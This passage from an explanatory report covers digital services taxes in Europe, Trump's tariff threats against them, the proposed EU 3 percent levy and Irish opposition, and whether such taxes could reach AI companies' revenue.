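India has also dropped its levy, but several European countries have kept theirs. The table uses figures from CCIA, a technology industry lobby group that opposes the taxes, as given in *CCIA Releases Report on Cost, Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (Wham, 2026).

| Country | Revenue in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Britain | $1.25 billion |
| France | $875 million |
| Italy | $720 million |
| Spain | $463 million |
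| Austria | $155 million |

CCIA puts the total at about $3.6 billion, slightly more than the sum of these figures, and calls it a record. Trump has tried to stop the taxes from spreading. In June 2026 he threatened an immediate 100 percent tariff on all goods from any country that imposed one, and said it would override existing trade deals, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). But his legal power to do this was limited. In February the Supreme Court had struck down the tariffs he imposed under emergency powers, and the law he used to replace them allows tariffs for only 150 days. He could still use other trade laws, but they require an investigation first.

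The European Union is now considering its own tax. On 21 November António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, proposed a 3 percent tax on revenue from online advertising, digital marketplaces and the sale of user data. It would apply to companies with more than €750 million in worldwide revenue and €50 million in digital revenue in the EU. The European Commission expects it to raise about €5.9 billion a year for the EU budget, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services*. The budget summit ended early without a deal, but Germany, which has long opposed the tax, has reportedly become more open to it. Rudl (2026), in *In welche Richtung die Digitalsteuer gehen kann*, quotes a member of the European Parliament's negotiating team who thinks American trade threats are less likely since Trump's party did badly in the midterm elections.

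Ireland has promised to oppose the plan. Its Europe minister called damage to business "self-defeating", according to Euronews' *EU budget talks* (2026). The government also has its own revenue to protect, because more money for the EU from Google and Facebook could mean less for Dublin, according to The Irish Times' *Alarm bells will have gone off in Dublin* (2026). EU tax laws need the agreement of every member state, so Ireland could block the plan alone.

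Even if the tax passes, it will probably not cover most AI revenue, because the proposal does not mention subscriptions or sales of AI services to businesses. Adding them would not raise much yet. If European customers provided a fifth of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue, a 3 percent tax on that fifth would raise about $650 million a year, and few governments would risk a trade war for that amount.

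Wossnig argues that the larger the rent, the stronger the case for accepting retaliation. The simulated levy raises 3.7 percent of output, which for Britain's economy at its present size would be nearly $150 billion a year, more than its goods exports to the United States. But a 10 percent levy can raise that share only if AI accounts for more than a third of the economy. A country that dependent on foreign AI would have more to fear from losing the service than from any tariff.
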